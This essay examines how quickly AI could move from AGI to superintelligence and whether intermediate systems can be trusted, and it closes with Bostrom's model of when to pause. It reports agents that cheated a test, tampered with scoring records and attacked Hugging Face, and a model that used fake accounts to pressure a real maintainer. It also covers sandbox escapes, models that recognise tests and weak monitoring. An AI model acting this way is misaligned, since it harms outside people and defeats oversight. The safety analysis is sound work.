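AI companies have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, because they started with a small share. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All the leading developers together probably used less than half. A company with an eighth of the world's supply can double its share at most three times. After that, its computing power can grow only as fast as the chip industry's output, and Epoch AI thinks the leading companies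 may get much closer to this limit within a few years.

Money and energy both limit how many chips a company can buy and run. Neither would stop a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without new hardware. They would matter a great deal if experiments were the main constraint, because a company would then need new data centres to keep speeding up. The length of the intermediate period would then depend partly on investors and power companies.

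A shortage of human text would probably slow AI progress much more in some fields than in others, because models can replace that text with their own data only where good results can be distinguished from bad ones. AI could keep improving quickly at programming while its progress in management or diplomacy slowed. Since an ASI has to outperform experts at almost everything, the slowest fields would determine when the period ended.

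### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Economists often cite this finding as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

In the toy model, that figure points toward accelerating progress, even though it sounds like evidence of a severe slowdown. Chip density doubled about twenty times over those four decades or so, while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times, which implies an *r* of about 5. If each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated very quickly. It did not, because better chips don't increase the number of human researchers.

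Returns to research have been much lower in other fields. For the American economy as a whole, the same work implies an *r* of roughly a third. AI software has improved so fast that it could be closer to chips than to the whole economy, but a field can also become harder as it matures. Bloom and colleagues therefore show that the number of researchers needed per discovery can rise steeply without preventing an explosion, as long as AI can expand the workforce faster than the difficulty grows.

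### Laboratories, concepts and human reviewers

Physical experiments do little to slow software research, which takes place inside computers, but they would slow the last part of the transition. An AI system might surpass every software company within months and then need years to get results from drug trials or new factories. The intermediate period would still be going on under DeepMind's definition, but it might have ended much earlier under MIRI's, which depends only on whether an AI could destroy humanity.

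Lerchner's abstraction barrier would affect software too. If AI can only recombine human concepts, the loop would run well until it had used up the useful combinations, and *r* would then drop sharply. Nobody has observed such a drop. A sign of the barrier would be that AI kept getting better at developing known methods while all the fundamentally new ones still came from people.

The people who remain in the process also slow it down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Engineers know this problem as Amdahl's law. Once part of a job is very fast, the slow part determines how long the whole job takes. A company can remove the bottleneck by letting AI review the code, but it then has to trust the AI's reviews.

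### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic assessed Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled its internal records from July, including staff messages, listed about 15,000 tasks involved in developing a model, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, people work without AI. At the second-highest,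 which counts as leading, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. At the highest, AI works with no human involvement.

None of the work reached the top level. More than 90% was at least collaborative, meaning that people and AI shared it.

Part of the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. If many tasks were just below the "AI-led" level in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved them all up to it at once. The remaining tasks may be much further from that level. Claude also did the rating, and a model could overrate its own contribution or misread records in which staff never wrote down their own thinking.

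Most importantly, the 26% measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how much faster research goes. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks and still save little time if the bottlenecks are in the other tasks. Or it might speed up research as a whole severalfold by making people much faster at the work they still lead.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement by having it choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing what to try next is a large part of research, so this is a more direct sign of automation than the amount of code Claude writes. But the experiment covers only single decisions, and a researcher who makes those well can still pursue the wrong project.

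### Whether AI progress has sped up

Public tests had suggested for some time that AI progress was accelerating. The length of the tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to The Next Web, which used figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure.

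Epoch AI also found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024, around the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

One of those measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The scores no longer fit that explanation when the company's unreleased models are included.

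The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Using Anthropic's version of the index, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

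Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

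Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" if its pace doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra also argues that if the pace of progress doubles, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by far more than two. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which AI research doesn't speed up, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips is unchanged, labour must be multiplied by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine. Researchers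 also use up ideas sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of the labour multiplier to ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a multiplier of about twelve.

If AI continued to speed up its own development in this way, the simplest extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if AI's contribution grows quickly enough to offset both the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limits on computing power. A doubled pace over one year doesn't show that it will. Even if *r* is well below 1, progress can speed up for a while as AI takes over more of the research, then slow down when little is left to take over.

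Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but research compute, which companies use for experiments, is separate. A company has good reason to buy more research compute when its researchers become more productive. After allowing for research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, the present acceleration depends partly on chips and will be harder to sustain once companies can no longer increase their share of the world's supply.

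### What forecasters expect

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics, but proofs don't require large experiments. The software loop may therefore run more slowly than progress in mathematics suggests.

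Erdil has long stressed the opposite consideration, arguing in *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025) that AI research can't speed itself up very far without much more computing power, and that AI still lacked many of the abilities needed to replace workers. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, which is high for someone on the slower side of the debate.

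*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, described a transition of about a year, in which AI surpassed the best human programmers in early 2027 and became superintelligent around the end of that year. At the end of 2025 the team published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier one, mainly because they expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's finding is evidence against that change. Mowshowitz writes that the finding puts progress several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* timeline, and Kokotajlo now thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not.

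Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd says other methods give similar dates. But a figure that rises from 1% to 26% can't keep growing at that rate for long, and the last few per cent of the work may well be the hardest to automate.

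Experts have also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 15% to 30% in 2026.

Most of these forecasts give a date for some level of AI, not the time between AGI and ASI. A forecaster could expect AGI in 2040 and superintelligence six months later, or AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2050. Erdil's late date for automation is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how much time people would have afterwards.

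Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, trace the different dates to disagreements about whether present methods can reach AGI, how fast AI would then spread through the economy, and how fast its abilities would grow once it could help improve them. Only the third disagreement is directly about how long the intermediate period would last. Even if all of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about adoption are right, laboratories could still get from AGI to ASI before most firms had changed how they work.

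Some of the disagreement comes from definitions and wording. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in a different way can shift survey answers by ten to fifteen years. But people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data, also reach very different conclusions. One would expect this if the answer depended on a number like *r*, which nobody has measured well. Lowering *r* from 1.5 to 0.7 changes the estimate from two years to twenty-seven.

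### What would settle the matter

Sarma and colleagues think the most useful early sign of a rapid gain in AI abilities is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that forecasters should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. This threshold needs a careful definition, because whether Anthropic has passed it depends on what counts as substantially automated. Claude leads 26% of the work there, well short of half, but the share is more than 90% if collaborative work also counts.

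A better test would measure the software loop directly. Each month, companies could report how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of ability and how much they use for experiments. If software efficiency doubled ever faster while research compute stayed level, *r* would be above 1. If each doubling took longer even as AI did more of the work, the loop would be weakening. The measure should include tasks that are hard to check, since performance on those may determine when AI meets DeepMind's standard for superintelligence.

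Waiting for the trend to show whether *r* is high or low could take too long. After one year, the toy model produces about 2.3 doublings with *r* at 1.5 and 1.8 with *r* at 0.7, a difference smaller than METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's pace. After two years the totals are 7.5 and 2.9, which are easy to tell apart. But with *r* at 1.5, only five months would then remain before the model reached infinity, which no real system can do, and a real system might already be superintelligent.

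Experiments could give an answer sooner. A company could randomly assign some research projects to teams with the same number of chips but very different amounts of AI labour, and others to teams with the same amount of AI labour but different numbers of chips. The results would show how well AI labour and chips can replace each other, which Whitfill and Wu had to infer from the history of four companies. An outside evaluator would need to see the full results, and the company would have to let the evaluator publish more than METR could.

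## Whether intermediate systems can be trusted

Faster progress leaves less time to test how new systems behave, and the available tests are weak. Nobody knows how to measure general ability or good conduct above human level, a gap that Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem.

Training makes the problem worse, because strong optimisation exploits whatever a test doesn't measure. If a test of honesty checks only whether each statement is true, training can produce a model that makes only true statements but leaves out inconvenient facts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. When companies report good results on alignment tests, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

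### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to be working alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

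According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with its records. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

The agents therefore attacked an outside company for a test score. This required only that they care too much about an ordinary assignment and too little about anyone else, whereas arguments about takeover usually start from an AI that wants resources or power.

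The forum version of *Brief independent investigation* describes one agent that concluded another was acting maliciously and refused to take part. In a simulated conference run by Paglieri and colleagues, some agents reported others for cheating. Agents in a group can therefore disagree about misconduct, and developers can build on that, although the refusal at Hugging Face didn't stop the other agents.

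### An attack on a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests that month. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The other models took such actions in 1 of their 79 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for publicly released models were off.

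In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a character in the exercise, so the institute's researchers wanted to know whether it had made an honest mistake.

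Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either asked the model directly about the maintainer or let it continue, with another program inventing the responses so that nothing reached the internet.

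After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A model that had only misunderstood the situation would have stopped once it had the facts. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching the conclusions that allowed it to finish its task. They collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many real programmers do. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the person it planned to attack must be part of it. In 12%, it took the year 2026 as a sign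 that the world around it was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

All these errors favoured continuing the attack. Mythos 5 also made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

Other models showed a gap between what they said and what they did. In the main comparison, six of the seven models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

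This weakens two of the easiest ways to check on an AI. Asking a model what it thinks is right may reveal little about what it will do several hours into a difficult task. Reading its reasoning may not help much either. Anthropic had found similar incidents of its own. In one, its monitoring system would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

### How common such conduct is

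The institute's researchers tested whether the attack was an isolated event by building 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and running eight models through them several times. Each simulation began after earlier attempts at the task had failed, which gave the model a reason to look for another way in. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main rationale in its reasoning when it did not.

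| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
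| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is much less reassuring, because a model that holds back only for lack of ability may stop holding back once it becomes more capable. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. Their rate of attempts rose from 0% to 7% and then 32% as they became more capable. Anthropic's rate rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5, though the 8% may be too low, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

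Anthropic has also searched its own records, and the results suggest that severe incidents are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. An outside partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

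The sample was very large, but the first stage of the search looked only for signs of internet access, so it could not find misconduct that stayed inside the company's own systems. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four cases. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it might have accepted the same bad excuses.

A low rate can still matter if there are enough agents. Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in one of 300 runs. If a million copies with the same tendency each faced one such situation, more than 3,000 would attempt an attack.

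### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic's newest models reach outside a test sandbox much less often than Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's November figures for tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

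The newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested. In the institute's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but later Anthropic models raised it much more often. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of cases in one test.

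Suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in 60% of the tests it mistakes for real work, and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of tests, it has about a 41% chance of passing any one test and about a 1 in 7,000 chance of passing ten in a row. If it recognises 96%, it has about a 78% chance of passing all ten. Ten clean results would therefore be strong evidence of good alignment in the first case and almost none in the second.

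The real effect is probably smaller. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and a well-aligned model might also consider this and behave the same either way. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

Models sometimes also suspect that their surroundings are fake, which may bias results in the opposite direction. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more readily than it would in real life. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. It was right about the tools, but Mythos 5 was wrong about the maintainer in the original incident, and OpenAI has found models suspecting a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. The institute therefore recommends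 that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

### What training can repair

Some alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. In a separate test, where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, this training cut misconduct to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

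Teaching reasons therefore worked better than teaching the answers to a test. The result is directly relevant to Mythos 5, which was not equally good at advising people well and acting well itself. But a fictional dilemma takes much less time than a long hacking task with repeated failures, and the institute suspects that alignment training carries over less well to such tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in December. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over, since Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out.

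A model that behaves well alone can also behave worse in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks, and traced much of the teams' worse conduct to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent checked less, and agents more often ignored problems or passed them on. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish safety rules for the team, but letting agents criticise one another did not reliably help.

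These fixes are easy to adopt, and human organisations have long used them. But they address carelessness, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were cooperating very well. A safety lead that was as focused on the score as the other agents might have joined the attack.

A set of experiments that Anthropic published with outside researchers is especially concerning for plans to use AI to help align its successors. In high-stakes simulations, leading models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence the outcome. Labelling transcripts is routine work in alignment research, and Anthropic used Claude for very similar work in its search for incidents.

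### Low risk for lack of ability

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* for August 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. It judged the models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, abilities they could use without anyone noticing) and very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affected everything they did. It also argued that if the models did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

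METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

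The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. These limits don't make the criticism less credible, because a company has little reason to show reviewers evidence that makes it look worse than it is.

If an intermediate system lacks the ability to cause serious harm, that is a good reason for confidence, whether or not the system is well disposed towards people. But intermediate systems will keep gaining abilities, so this reason must stop applying at some point before ASI. If the other layers haven't become stronger by then, the same method of assessment would no longer support the conclusion that the risk is low.

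That point may not be far off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limit of its argument, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

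Claims about a model's ability also depend on tests, and the model could deliberately do badly on them. Developers would therefore need some confidence in the model's honesty before relying on evidence that it is too weak to be dangerous.

### What each side can take from the record

Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that developers still can't reliably determine what their training teaches. Mythos 5 had the relevant facts and could state the right answer, but it attacked anyway. The rise in suspicion of tests also fits their claim that good behaviour Before is weak evidence about behaviour After. But the record offers little support for their near-certainty of extinction. The institute thinks the model was probably trying to finish its assigned task. Pursuing a task too hard is easier to fix than a settled wish to replace humanity, though it could still be deadly in a sufficiently capable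 system.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had expressed a milder version of this worry before these incidents. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones.

The fall from Mythos 5's 60% to Mythos 5.1's 0.3% is the best evidence in favour of small steps, if it reflects better alignment. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 is evidence against small steps, since the more capable model behaved far worse. Motivated reasoning is a particular danger when using AI in alignment research, because an assistant set on finishing a safety assessment might convince itself that the next model should pass.

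Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that ordinary security would have prevented much of this, because the institute had switched on internet access and Anthropic's partner had misconfigured its test. UK AISI agrees that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. But skilled organisations keep failing to build such environments. Järviniemi and colleagues list incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. A policy of controlling AI without aligning it therefore can't assume that competent people will get containment right.

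The incidents also complicate competition between states. An AI can attack foreign organisations without orders from any official, and the victim's government may not believe that the attack came from a badly contained test.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers could start by finding out what caused the misconduct. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR suspects that training rewards models for reaching convenient conclusions, but it doesn't have enough information about the training process to check. A company could train two versions of a model, one with the suspected rewards and one without, and compare their behaviour.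 If removing the rewards also removed the misconduct in unfamiliar tasks, the company would have much better grounds for trusting the fix.

Companies also need to measure how good their tests are. One team could train a model with a hidden fault, and another could try to find it without knowing what it was. Anthropic already uses some deliberately flawed training processes as evidence in its risk report. If outside teams found nine out of ten planted faults, including in models that suspected a test, a clean result on a real model would be good evidence that it had no hidden fault, but if they found only three, it would be very weak evidence. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise naturally, so their detection rate would be an upper estimate of the rate for natural faults.

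Test awareness is harder to remove. Researchers can build tests from records of real work and check whether a model's behavior changes with its level of test awareness. They can also compare test results with the same model's behavior in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved as rarely in millions of real tasks as it does in tests, its good test results would be much more convincing, at least for its present level of ability.

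Outsiders would need far more access to check any of this. METR says a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, compared with the six days at OpenAI. One commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the American agency that investigates air crashes, by law if necessary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a precedent for voluntary access by taking part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from agents used inside the companies. The most capable systems of the intermediate period may be used internally for months before anyone outside can test them.

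## When to pause, and whether anyone could

Developers who can't tell whether a system is trustworthy could wait until they can, but in the meantime people would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and tries to work out when to operate.

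### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model offers two choices, an immediate launch or none at all. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

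(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1 in 40), and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The weights q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If medicine added only 20 years and quality of life stayed the same, the limit would be 33% instead of 97%. With the same 20 years but twice the quality of life, it would be 67%.

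The 97% figure marks the point where average life expectancy stops rising, and it is a poor guide to what anyone should accept. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would then count as a small improvement, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 42.

The figure also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year now. Bostrom tries discounting future years by 3% a year, so that a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a present one. With his other numbers unchanged and no gain in quality of life, this lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. He also allows for people valuing each extra year less than the one before. Using a value from health economics for the strength of this effect, he finds that it alone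 lowers the limit only to about 93%.

### How long to wait

Most advocates of a pause want a later launch, not a permanent halt. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall as safety research continues. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous yearly rate *r*, the wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Otherwise, waiting pays until another year of safety work would reduce the risk by less than the year's ordinary deaths cost. The formula gives these waits, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life:

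| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No wait | No wait | 26 years |
| 5% | No wait | 8.8 years | 20 years |
| 10% | No wait | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little. The risk at launch can still be alarming after a long wait. Someone who starts at 50% and waits 9.4 years, with the risk falling 10% a year, launches at about 19%.

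The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by the same 10% a year, a patient with five years to live would want to launch once it was below about 65%, while someone with sixty years left would wait until it reached about 13%. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

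### A short pause at a late stage

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI, when researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once a system is ready to launch, they can examine it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate again for several years, and very slow after that.

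Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. Three months of intensive work halve it to 10%, while about 0.6% of people die of ordinary causes. Another year halves it again to 5%, while about 2.5% die. After that, the risk falls by a tenth each year, so the next year would remove only half a percentage point while another 2.5% die. The best pause therefore lasts about fifteen months.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In some, it is even worth reaching AGI sooner than expected, so that the period of rapid safety progress begins while more people are still alive. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

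This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has measured. People who want AI to help align its successors have similar hopes, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive test comes only once a system could take over. The model also places the danger at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch. A company that kept a far more capable system in its data centre for fifteen months would need much better containment than developers have managed so far.

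### Letting tests set the date

Nobody will know the starting risk exactly. In another version of the model, it is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

Leaving aside the safety work between tests, passing one test lowers the average risk estimate from 50% to about 20%, and passing a second lowers it to about 12%. Failing the first test raises it to about 80%. The best plan is therefore to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. A launch date fixed in advance would be too late if the system is safe or too early if it is dangerous.

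This model assumes that AI systems do not game the tests, which may not be true in practice. During 2026, AI systems more often identified tests as possible tests. This is a direct problem for the policy, because a pass from a system that recognises the test should leave the estimate at about 50%. Bostrom adds the condition that the people in charge must be willing and able to delay when the results are bad.

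### Counting future generations

All these results take what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only people alive today. In the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's whole future, but left it out for length. He also appears to have written a reply in the discussion of the paper, saying that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible one.

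Counting future people can reverse the advice. Humanity survives individual deaths because others are born, so the danger in waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, destroys humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year, the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch secures an enormous future. Launching immediately is then best for existing people, but waiting about 22 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%, is best for humanity as a whole.

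That reversal depends on how dangerous the wait is. If other threats had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the best length for the wait would fall to about sixteen months. Intermediate systems could raise the danger, for instance by helping people make biological weapons.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that it is rational for selfish actors to accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always help. For example, a ruler who used Bostrom's simple rule would refuse to launch at a 98% risk. If a new safety technique cut the risk to 90%, the ruler would launch, and the technique would have left humanity worse off.

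### How a pause can go wrong

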